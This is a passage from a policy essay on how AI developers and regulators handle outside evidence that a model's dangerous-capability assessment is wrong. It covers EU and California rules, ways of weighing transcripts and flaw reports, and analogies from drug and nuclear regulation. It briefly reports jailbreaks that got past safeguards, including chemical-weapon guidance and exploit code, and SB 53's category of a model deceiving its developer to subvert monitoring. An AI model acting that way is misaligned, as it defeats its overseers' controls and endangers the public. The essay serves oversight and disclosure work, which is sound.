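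The fourth example, a near miss, is less useful to the biologist. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A terrorist attack that was planned with the model and failed at the last step would meet this definition. A supervised experiment on a harmless stand-in probably wouldn't, because nobody came close to being hurt.

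When there are grounds for an update, the company has to repeat the full process it went through before release. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, so evidence about biology needn't reopen a finding about cyberattacks.

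The company must also include qualified outside evaluators in the full process, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already accepted, or the company searches early and finds nobody suitable. Using outside evaluators partly addresses the problem of a company checking its own mistake, but the company still decides whether there are reasonable grounds to begin the process.

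### Deadlines and the six-month rule

The Code sets the following time limits for updates:

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company becomes aware of reasonable grounds | "A reasonable amount of time" to complete the update |
| The company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Complete the reassessment before releasing the change |
| The company approves an updated report | Five business days to give the AI Office access |
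| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months |
| A model used as a safe point of comparison loses that status | Six months to find another or assess the dependent models fully |

The biologist's case falls under the first row, which is the vaguest. Another part of the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, so a careful reassessment would need roughly a month of testing at minimum. A week is too soon for an outsider to expect a new report, but a company that has not begun testing after several months would find it hard to call the delay reasonable.

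The five-business-day limit doesn't help much, because it starts only after the company's own approval. The AI Office may allow a further delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and promptly supplies an interim report.

The six-month rule has essentially the same three exceptions as OpenAI's version. One of them, the exception for unchanged capabilities, looked like a problem for the biologist. In the Code, these exceptions apply only to the scheduled update, so a company with reasonable grounds to doubt its assessment can't rely on them.

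The last row of the table concerns models cleared by comparison. A company can treat a new model as similarly safe or safer if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The reference model may be one the company released before the Code was published, in which case it may never have gone through the Code's full process. It loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks aren't acceptable. Evidence against one old model can therefore force a company to reconsider several newer ones. Six months is a long time to leave those newer models on the market when the justification for them no longer holds.

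### What signatories have to watch

A company can't act on evidence that it never sees, so the Code also requires monitoring after release. One stated purpose is to find out whether a Model Report needs an update. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists examples of methods that companies have to take into account:

- feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms
- bug bounties, community-run evaluations and public leaderboards
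- public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware
- research with universities, civil society, regulators and independent researchers

The Code is stricter about serious incidents. To find them, signatories have to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also have to make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents, either to the company or to the AI Office.

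If a biologist publishes the transcripts in a paper or on a public forum, they will therefore be in a place that companies are supposed to monitor. The Code doesn't require a company to answer every post, or to record why it dismissed one. A company could monitor diligently and read the biologist's paper without telling anyone what it concluded.

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free and adequate access to their models after release. This covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering), where these exist. The duty doesn't apply to models that count as similarly safe or safer.

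Access to the version with the fewest safeguards would help the biologist a great deal, because when the public model refuses a request, it would be hard to tell whether the model is able to help. But companies choose their evaluators by criteria they must publish, and they can set stricter criteria for the less protected versions, so an unknown biologist with a good idea may not qualify.

Once evaluators have access, a company may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. An honest evaluator can therefore pressure a company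 that would prefer to keep a result quiet.

### Going to the regulator

If the company does nothing, the biologist can write to the AI Office, but this may not start a formal process. The Act's right to lodge a complaint belongs to downstream providers, businesses that build somebody else's model into their own AI systems. An independent researcher has a better chance through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

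According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert has to give reasons and include a contact point for the company, a description of the relevant facts, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including any it gathered on its own initiative.

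"Reason to suspect" is an easier test to meet than "reasonable grounds to believe", so the panel could raise an alert about evidence that a company had fairly judged too weak to require an update. In practice, the vote may be a bigger obstacle than the test. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so the biologist would have to convince many experts.

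An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate. Under Article 90 of the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. However, Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations".

The most relevant of those powers is in Article 92, which allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself on two grounds, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The first is to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested isn't enough. The second is to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which suggests that the Office doesn't have to wait for one. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026,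 and companies that refuse access face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

An evaluation under Article 92 could settle the biologist's claim far better than the biologist could. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access suited to the evaluation's aims, including to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. It can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they have had with the company in at least the previous 12 months, and can appoint members of the scientific panel without a further selection procedure.

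The same regulation explicitly allows the Commission to reopen proceedings it has closed against a company if it based its decision on "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information", or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The first ground applies even if the model itself has not changed. A developer could use almost the same wording in a rule for reopening its capability assessments.

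The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds, on an initial review, that the company appears to have broken the Act. Evidence of a dangerous capability wouldn't be enough without an apparent infringement, such as a failure to assess the risk properly.

### California mostly waits for harm

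California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

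- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

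Deception is the only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that can count without anybody being harmed, and it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. The biologist's transcripts don't fit any of the four, so the biologist has no incident to report through the channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide for the public.

The law's disclosure rules don't fill the gap. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes a related clause that requires a large developer to explain how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Like several of the company frameworks, this clause depends on a change to the model, so the transcripts don't trigger it.

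SB 53 could still affect what a company says about the transcripts. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's staff confirmed the biologist's result, the company could no longer safely tell the public that its model can't help novices. This might give a company a reason not to check such results, though deliberate ignorance might not count as good faith.

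New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### METR's version of the triggers

The Code leaves each company to choose the trigger points at which it will run quick tests. METR's example framework is a useful attempt to turn the Code's general language into instructions that staff could follow. METR doesn't recommend it as an ideal policy and says it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

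In the November 2025 version, the imaginary company runs light tests during development at points that include:

- each doubling of effective compute, a measure of training that also counts improvements in method
- the end of each phase of post-training, which refines a model after its main training run
- the moment before new teams get access, or before the model gets new tools
- the appearance of new capabilities on benchmarks

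These triggers are easy to apply because an engineer can tell whether most of them have happened. But almost all of them are things the company does, and none is a report from outside. An outsider's finding is considered only later, under the rules for updating a Model Report.

METR's rules follow the Code closely but differ in two ways. First, METR adds "elicitation" to the ways in which a model's capabilities can change. If an outsider finds a better way to prompt a model, the company would have to treat this as a change in capability even though the weights are the same, which closes the loophole about unchanged models. Second, METR replaces the Code's broad phrase about developments suggesting that an assessment is materially inaccurate with "material changes in any of the inputs" to the decision that the risk is acceptable. New evidence could count as a changed input, but the Code's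 wording covers it more plainly.

METR also shows how a precise threshold makes outside evidence easier to judge. Its August 2025 version sets a cybersecurity tier that a model reaches with a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outside group could test this directly, and if it found that success rate, the company would find it hard to dispute that the result mattered. A similar tier for biology would be harder to write, because timed puzzles are a poor substitute for observing a novice work in a laboratory.

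### What "reasonable grounds" leaves undecided

The Code defines neither "reasonable grounds" nor "materially undermined". The High Court of Australia interpreted similar language in George v Rockett (1990). It held that reasonable grounds for a belief require facts that would lead a reasonable person to hold it, and that a belief needs more support than a suspicion. EU courts don't have to follow this decision, but it is a natural reading. It would mean that a company can't escape the duty just by sincerely refusing to believe the evidence.

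Suppose a developer accepted a model's biology risk because novices failed one laboratory step even with its help. A biologist then publishes transcripts in which two students complete that step with the model. The experiment had no comparison group, and nobody has repeated it.

The company might reply that two students don't prove the model has reached the threshold. That is true, but the duty doesn't depend on it. The company needs grounds to believe that its justification is in trouble, and the justification has to include a safety margin. In the earlier notation, the tests gave a score *m* and the threshold is *T*. Suppose the company accepted the risk because *m* was at least *k* below *T*. If the biologist's method raises the score to *m*′, the justification fails once

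*T* − *m*′ < *k*.

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 70 and requires a margin of 15 points below it. Its model scores 45, which leaves a margin of 25. If an outsider's test then produces a score of 60, the model is still below the threshold, but the margin is only 10 and the company's stated reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. Real margins are rarely this exact, and companies may describe them only in words, but an outsider can still materially undermine a justification without proving that a model is dangerous.

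It is less clear how sure the company has to be. Suppose its experts think there is a 30% chance that the transcripts are genuine and would withstand scrutiny. The company could argue that it has no duty to act, because a reasonable person might not believe a claim with a 30% chance of being true. But a 30% chance of having wrongly cleared a model of biological weapons risk is alarming. The Code's preamble supports a more cautious reading, since it endorses the precautionary principle and states that companies should interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

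The company could probably learn more within days by trying the same prompts on its low-refusal model. The Code requires it to monitor outside sources and deepen its assessment based on what it finds, but doesn't clearly require it to check a particular claim. A company that never ran the prompts could stay at 30% indefinitely. I think the preamble makes this a poor excuse for not running them, though a company's lawyers might disagree.

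The word "materially" is also hard to apply, because its effect depends on how the company wrote its justification. If the failed laboratory step was the only reason for accepting the risk, the transcripts undermine the whole argument, but if the company also relied on four other steps at which novices failed, it could say that the argument still holds. A company that gave only a vague overall judgement would be the hardest to challenge, since no single result would clearly contradict that judgement.

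The company makes all these judgements first. The AI Office can question them later, but it may not know the transcripts exist unless somebody sends them. A specific condition in the Model Report, like the one suggested earlier for OpenAI, would avoid much of the argument, because the Code's first example would then apply. The company and the biologist would only have to establish whether the students completed the step and whether they succeeded because of the model.

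## Judging whether an outside claim is credible

Before committing to a month of testing, a developer's reviewers can check whether the biologist's transcripts justify it. They can ask which model produced the transcripts, whether full logs exist, who did what, how many attempts failed, and whether anyone else has had the same result. These questions are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a reviewer can often deal with a weak claim in an afternoon.

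### What each answer is worth

A reviewer updates the odds that the claim is true by multiplying them by each answer's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9, so an answer with a ratio of 4 changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

The table applies this to the biologist's claim. The starting probability and the ratios are invented.

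| Question | Answer | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any questions | | | 10% |
| Which model? | The exact version that the developer assessed | 2 | 18% |
| Are there logs? | Yes, and they match the developer's own records | 4 | 47% |
| Who did what? | The model found the fault in the experiment without hints | 3 | 73% |
| How many attempts failed? | The biologist kept no count | 1/2 | 57% |
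| Has anyone confirmed it? | A second laboratory got the same result | 10 | 93% |

The multiplication is valid only if each answer adds new information. A forger would make up the version number along with the conversation, so a reviewer who counts the two as separate evidence will end up too confident.

To fix a reported flaw, a developer needs to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, not just the product's name. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

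An outside claim can correctly name the model the user selected even though a different model answered. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the company's classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests) block a request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user gets a notice, but a cropped screenshot may leave it out. If the biologist's answers came from a different model, they are weak evidence against the standing conclusion, though they may be worth examining as evidence about the other model.

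Screenshots are easy to fake. A full transcript with the settings, tool calls and times lets a reviewer see what came before the answer in the screenshot, and the developer may be able to compare it with its own record of the session. How much a missing transcript counts against a claim depends on who is making the claim. A researcher running a trial should have kept one, but a student who used a phone app last month may not have. A biologist may also have a good reason not to post transcripts that could help an attacker, but can send them privately.

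The reviewer then has to separate what the model did from what its tools and users did. Suppose a student's experiment fails and a biologist asks the model, "Could it be the temperature?" If the model agrees and the student succeeds, the biologist solved the problem. The success would have been about as likely with a useless model, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is little evidence of the model's capability. The model may also have looked the answer up. That result could still matter, because attackers can search the web too.

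Failed attempts are the easiest thing to leave out. Suppose a student with a useless model completes the step by luck 5% of the time, and a student with a helpful one completes it half the time. If the biologist tried one student, a success is ten times more likely with the helpful model. But suppose the biologist tried 20 students and mentions only that somebody succeeded. With a useless model, the chance of at least one success is

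1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a biologist makes 20 attempts and reports only one success, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 for a single attempt to about 1.6. At least one success in 20 is almost certain with a helpful model, but it is also likely with an unhelpful one. The biologist can fix this by reporting every attempt. Ten successes out of 20 would be far stronger evidence than one out of one.

Discarded attempts matter less when anyone can recognise a success. An attacker can run 20 pieces of attack code and keep the one that works, while a novice with 20 laboratory protocols may not know which to trust. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, where a jailbreak gets a lower score for capability gain if the user needs expertise to pick out the good answers.

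Independent confirmation usually does the most to raise the probability that a claim is true. Reposts of the biologist's screenshots add nothing, however many there are. If a second laboratory repeats the trial with the same prompts and gets the same result, fraud or luck becomes much less likely. Writing its own prompts also guards against hints hidden in the originals. The developer can repeat the test itself, but that takes more work and can wait until the claim has passed the easier checks.

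### Reputation should set the speed

A laboratory known for careful trials deserves a higher starting probability than an anonymous account, and reviewers can reasonably read its report first. But reputation is a poor reason to leave a report unread, because reviewers who do so never see the answers that could raise a low starting probability. The five ratios in the table multiply to 120, so a stranger who starts at 2% and gives the same answers ends at 71%, which is far too high to ignore for a claim about biological weapons.

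Developers sometimes ignore reports from strangers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a report that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI's safety address in October 2025. It concerned a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper says he received only an automated reply.

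A report from a well-known company can be given too much weight. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic suspended both for all users because it couldn't reliably check nationalities. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the report. If its tests are right, though, the finding was real but less alarming than the reaction implied. The researchers' reputation was a good reason to examine the report quickly, but it wasn't evidence of how serious the finding was.

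The main objection to reading every report is that anonymous ones take the most work to check. Reviewers may be unable to ask follow-up questions or find out whether the sender has relevant skills or works for a competitor. A promise to read everything may also attract many poor reports.

Requiring a minimum of evidence shifts part of this burden to the claimant. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who report jailbreaks and other safety issues to include enough detail for the company to replicate them. For security vulnerabilities, it asks for supporting details such as logs, code and proofs of concept. A sender can supply all of this anonymously. Inventing transcripts to support a made-up story takes more work than attaching real ones, which can be done in minutes.

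Requiring a minimum of evidence shifts only part of the work of checking a claim to the person making it, because chatbots can write convincing fake transcripts. The developer could therefore ask for the time of the session and the exact wording of a prompt, and check them against its own records if it still has them. The minimum must also be one that outsiders can meet. A company that demanded a controlled trial before reading a report would turn away a biologist with a credible concern as well as people with baseless claims.

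Anthropic accepts a similar burden when it makes claims itself. It generally has a human researcher confirm a vulnerability before reporting it to another organisation, and it labels findings that came from AI. It also contacts a project before sending it a large number of findings.

### Standard reports and who accepts them

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI that covers flaws beyond security.

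Longpre and a large group of co-authors made a more detailed proposal in 2025. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules of good faith such as protecting users' privacy
- legal and technical protection for honest researchers, so that companies don't sue them or ban their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports between companies and track what each one did

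The coordination center matters because models with similar designs or training data often have the same flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may leave the customers of several others exposed.

In July 2026, several of the same people released FLARE-AI, a working tool that implements part of this. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and people can submit it anonymously, which only 3 of the 12 existing systems in the survey allowed. The tool accepts reports of any flaw or hazard, so the biologist could use it, and it is meant to send one report to every affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it is still a demonstration and delivers to only a few of them.

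OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons. Researchers must apply to join, and participants sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

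After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme in which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak in the model without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The same effort includes a draft severity scale that runs from 0 to 4. Its criteria include how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how much effort an attack would take and how easily an attacker could find the technique.

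These programmes are mainly for evidence about safeguards. A biologist who thinks a company has underestimated a model's capabilities has no dedicated channel and would probably have to use a general safety address. Developers could accept capability claims through the same forms with little extra work, since they would need the same details about versions, logs and attempts.

### How drug regulators handle weak reports

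Drug regulators deal with uncertain reports on a much larger scale. When a doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine, the cause may be that medicine, another medicine or an underlying illness. The European Medicines Agency calls such information a signal if it suggests a new causal link that is likely enough to justify checking.

European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which is due for an update, sets out what happens after someone detects a signal:

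1. **Validation.** Reviewers check whether the available documents contain enough evidence to justify further analysis.
2. **Confirmation.** Within 30 days, a designated reviewer or national authority decides whether the EU's drug safety committee should examine the signal.
3. **Prioritisation.** The committee decides whether the signal needs a full assessment and how soon, based on its possible effect on patients.
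4. **Assessment.** Experts consider all the available evidence and judge whether the medicine is responsible.

A signal can therefore be validated and confirmed without anyone concluding that the medicine caused the illness. An AI developer could likewise record that the biologist's claim deserves investigation without conceding that its capability assessment was wrong. This would make it less embarrassing to take a claim seriously.

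Prioritisation continues throughout the process. Everyone handling a signal has to keep asking how serious the harm could be, and regulators may take protective measures before the assessment ends. A rejected signal can be reconsidered, because it counts as refuted if reviewers can't establish a causal link "at that point in time". Reviewers also have to keep a record of their decisions and reasons, which makes it easier to return to a signal when new reports arrive.

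Several of the agency's tests for the strength of evidence are similar to the questions to ask about AI claims. Reviewers remove duplicate reports, look for other possible causes and check whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine. The biologist could apply the last test by having students attempt the laboratory step without the model.

When there are too many reports to read one by one, regulators use statistics to decide which to examine. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

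PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, and *b* is the number that link it to other reactions. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other medicines. The European Medicines Agency has used a rule that flags a pair if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1.

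Suppose 6 of a medicine's 200 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for all other medicines. The ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. The lower end of the interval is about 1.4, so the rule flags the pair. With 3 reports out of 100, the ratio is still 3, but the interval is wider because there are fewer reports. Its lower end is about 0.98, so the rule doesn't flag the pair.

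There is some evidence that this kind of screening helps. PharmTech reports that in a study by the agency, statistical screening could have detected safety issues earlier than routine methods in about 54% of the cases where it found a clinically important reaction. But the rule counts reports, not illnesses, and can't show cause. Publicity about an unfounded fear can produce a burst of reports, as can duplicates, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). If the threshold is too low, reviewers get more false alarms than they can handle, and if it is too high, they find real reactions late or never. The agency therefore gives special attention to a list of serious conditions often caused by medicines, whatever the statistics show, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*.

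AI developers should copy the sequence of steps but not the formula, because they have no comparable database of capability claims. Even if they had one, the number of reports would be little help in judging a claim, since a hundred people may repeat one mistaken post. A single complete transcript may be enough to reveal an ability that the developer's tests missed.

### PromptLock: a real program without a criminal

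In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the first known ransomware powered by AI (ESET, 2025). Ransomware locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money. ESET's researchers had found the program, which they named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a public malware database. It used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (ThaiCERT, *PromptLock*, 2025). The model wrote the attack scripts while the program ran, in response to prewritten prompts in the program.

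PromptLock turned out to be a prototype from New York University. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its creators had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it without knowing where it came from. ESET added an update on 3 September after the creators contacted the company. ESET had been fairly careful, since its press release of 27 August already called the program a proof of concept, but the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" suggested to many readers that criminals had begun using it.

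Asking who had written the program and whether anyone had used it on a victim would have exposed the error. ESET may have been unable to identify who wrote it, but the headlines would have been much calmer if the company had said, "We don't know who made this and have found no victims."

The mistake about who wrote PromptLock had little bearing on what the model could do. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the prototype, reports that open models can write working ransomware components and keep an attack going without human involvement. For someone assessing gpt-oss, this is better evidence than an unexplained file, because the researchers can describe their method and answer questions. It is weaker evidence of what novices could do, because people who study computer security designed the prompts. ESET maintained that PromptLock was still the first known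 case of its kind. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later found attackers using malware that relies on language models, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the threat because PromptLock was academic.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on the site and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

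Weil claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved problems listed as "open" on Bloom's site. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Asking who did what would have exposed this error too. The model's answers cited other people's papers, so a quick look would have shown that it had found the proofs rather than written them. An email to Bloom would also have settled it. Relying on the source's reputation would not have helped, because a senior executive at the company that built the model made the inflated claim, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated it.

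The model had still done something useful by finding solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. According to Bloom, the model found references, and Weil presented them as new solutions. Some critics overlooked the model's contribution, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

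The refutation applied to ten results from one model. Later models have solved some problems of this kind. Physics World reports, for example, that a user named Price solved Erdős problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly. A developer that had taken the October episode as evidence that language models couldn't do original mathematics would have needed to revise that view.

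## Judging whether the claim bears on a capability threshold

A claim can be true and still leave a capability assessment unchanged. To check whether a claim is material, a reviewer can assume it is entirely correct and ask whether the assessment's current conclusion would then change. If it wouldn't, the developer can record the claim without spending weeks verifying it.

### The parts of a threshold

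Most thresholds describe some combination of who would use the model, what they could do without it, what task they would carry out, how much the model would do alone, and how much harm would follow. Reviewers should check the claim against each part separately, because an alarming claim may match only one or two of them.

OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, for example, refer to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

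| Part | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None named | None named, though OpenAI worries about "unilateral actors" |
| Baseline | The bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks | Threats with no ready precedent |
| Task | Attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish, or find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or attack hardened targets with novel strategies |
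| Autonomy | The model automates the work | The model needs no human intervention, or only a high-level goal |
| Harm | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Catastrophe, for example through attacks on military or industrial systems |

Suppose a security researcher reports that a model found an unknown flaw in a popular web server and wrote a working exploit. The researcher chose the server, pointed the model to the right part of the code and corrected the exploit twice. The flaw is probably operationally relevant, since many organisations use the server. But because the researcher did some of the work, the report is weak evidence that the model can automate the whole process. It is much weaker evidence that the model meets the Critical threshold, which requires success against many systems without help.

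If the model had done the same thing alone on ten different servers, the claim would fit the High threshold well. The reviewer wouldn't need to determine whether the model could also run a whole attack, because either task is enough for High. The claim would still fall short of the Critical threshold unless the servers were hardened critical systems and the exploits covered every level of severity.

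One exploit can't show that a model succeeds against "many" systems, but ten researchers might each report an exploit in a different hardened system. A developer that closed every report as immaterial could miss that together they describe a model that meets the Critical threshold. The developer should therefore record which parts of the threshold each claim supports, so that later reviewers can combine the claims.

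OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", so two reviewers might disagree about whether a company with slightly outdated software qualifies. OpenAI's Governance Framework helps a little by naming small organisations as the actor in its matching tier and giving examples such as long, stealthy campaigns. A reviewer who rejects a claim because of an undefined term should write down how they interpreted the term. Otherwise the developer could choose a different meaning each time, depending on the evidence.

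### How the developer reached its conclusion

Developers often conclude that a model is below a threshold because it fails a task that any model above the threshold could do. One reliable success at the task defeats this argument, but doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold, because a model below it might also manage the task. OpenAI likewise writes in its Governance Framework that passing such a test "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

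The developer then needs another reason to rule out the threshold. If it can't find one, it has to admit that the model might be above the threshold. OpenAI has treated models as above a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, though it doesn't promise to do so every time. If it follows that practice, an outsider who disputes a finding that a model is below High only has to show that OpenAI's reasons for ruling out High are inadequate.

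How reliable the success must be depends on what the developer's tests excluded. Suppose the model failed a task in all 50 of the developer's attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^50.

If a model's true success rate on a task is above about 5.8%, it has less than a 5% chance of failing 50 independent attempts in a row. A developer that saw 50 straight failures therefore has good evidence against any higher rate with the prompts and tools it used. One success in 100 attempts by an outsider is consistent with that result, but an outsider who succeeds 12 times in 20 has almost certainly found a better way to elicit the ability.

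The single success in 100 could still matter, because a 1% success rate may be enough for attackers who can easily make many attempts and recognise when one works. In that case, the developer's 50 failures would have been too few to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The outside result would be consistent with the developer's data but would reveal a mistake in its reasoning.

If the developer already treats the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out, as with ChatGPT agent in biology, the same success matters only for judging whether the model reaches Critical. There may be no higher level left to check, as with Astra in cybersecurity. The evidence is still worth keeping, because the developer might later want to drop the precautionary classification.

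For a precautionary finding, evidence that the model lacks the ability can be more important. A large, careful trial in which novices gained nothing from the model might justify treating it as below High. Reviewers should test reassuring evidence the same way as alarming evidence, by asking which part of the threshold it addresses and whether it is strong enough to rule out that the model has reached that threshold.

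### A nuclear rule for reopening a closed record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear reactors, has a formal rule for new evidence. People who may be affected by a reactor can object to its licence at a hearing. Once the record of that hearing closes, anyone who wants the Commission to consider more evidence must file a motion to reopen it. Under *Motions to reopen*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.326), the motion must meet three conditions:

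- It is timely, although the presiding officer may consider an "exceptionally grave issue" that arrives late.
- It addresses a significant safety or environmental issue.
- It demonstrates that the evidence would probably have led to a materially different result if the hearing had considered it initially.

The motion must include affidavits (sworn statements) from relevant experts or people who know the facts. It must discuss each condition separately and explain why the evidence meets it. If the motion relies on a confidential informant, the person filing it must identify the informant to the presiding officer and request a protective order.

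The standards for reopening are strict because reopening can delay a licence. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to speed up hearings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that only critical issues should cause such delays. It worried that opponents could keep a record open by filing one inadmissible objection after another. The Commission published the final rule on 3 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. In proceedings announced on or after 3 December, objections that raise new issues after a set date will have to meet the reopening standards.

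AI developers could copy the condition about significance almost unchanged, using their capability thresholds to define what is significant. They could also ask claimants to address each part of a threshold separately, which would save reviewers a lot of work. Expert statements would help too, but developers shouldn't require them, because a student with complete logs can show what a model did without being an expert in biology.

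A strict deadline makes less sense for outside evidence about an AI model. The version of the rule proposed in the Federal Register (2026) gives objectors 30 days after new information becomes available, or 20 days in some proceedings, which stops them from saving up objections to delay a licence. But a model is no less dangerous because a biologist took six months to write up a trial, and the report doesn't by itself interrupt anyone's use of the model. Even in nuclear licensing, a pending motion to reopen doesn't necessarily stop a plant. ELR's *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986) summarises a ruling that the Commission could authorise full-power operation while two such motions were pending.

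The same proposal requires late objectors to rely on information that was previously unavailable and "materially different" from what they had before. Developers should copy this requirement because it would let them quickly reject claims they have already answered while still accepting old claims that come with new evidence.

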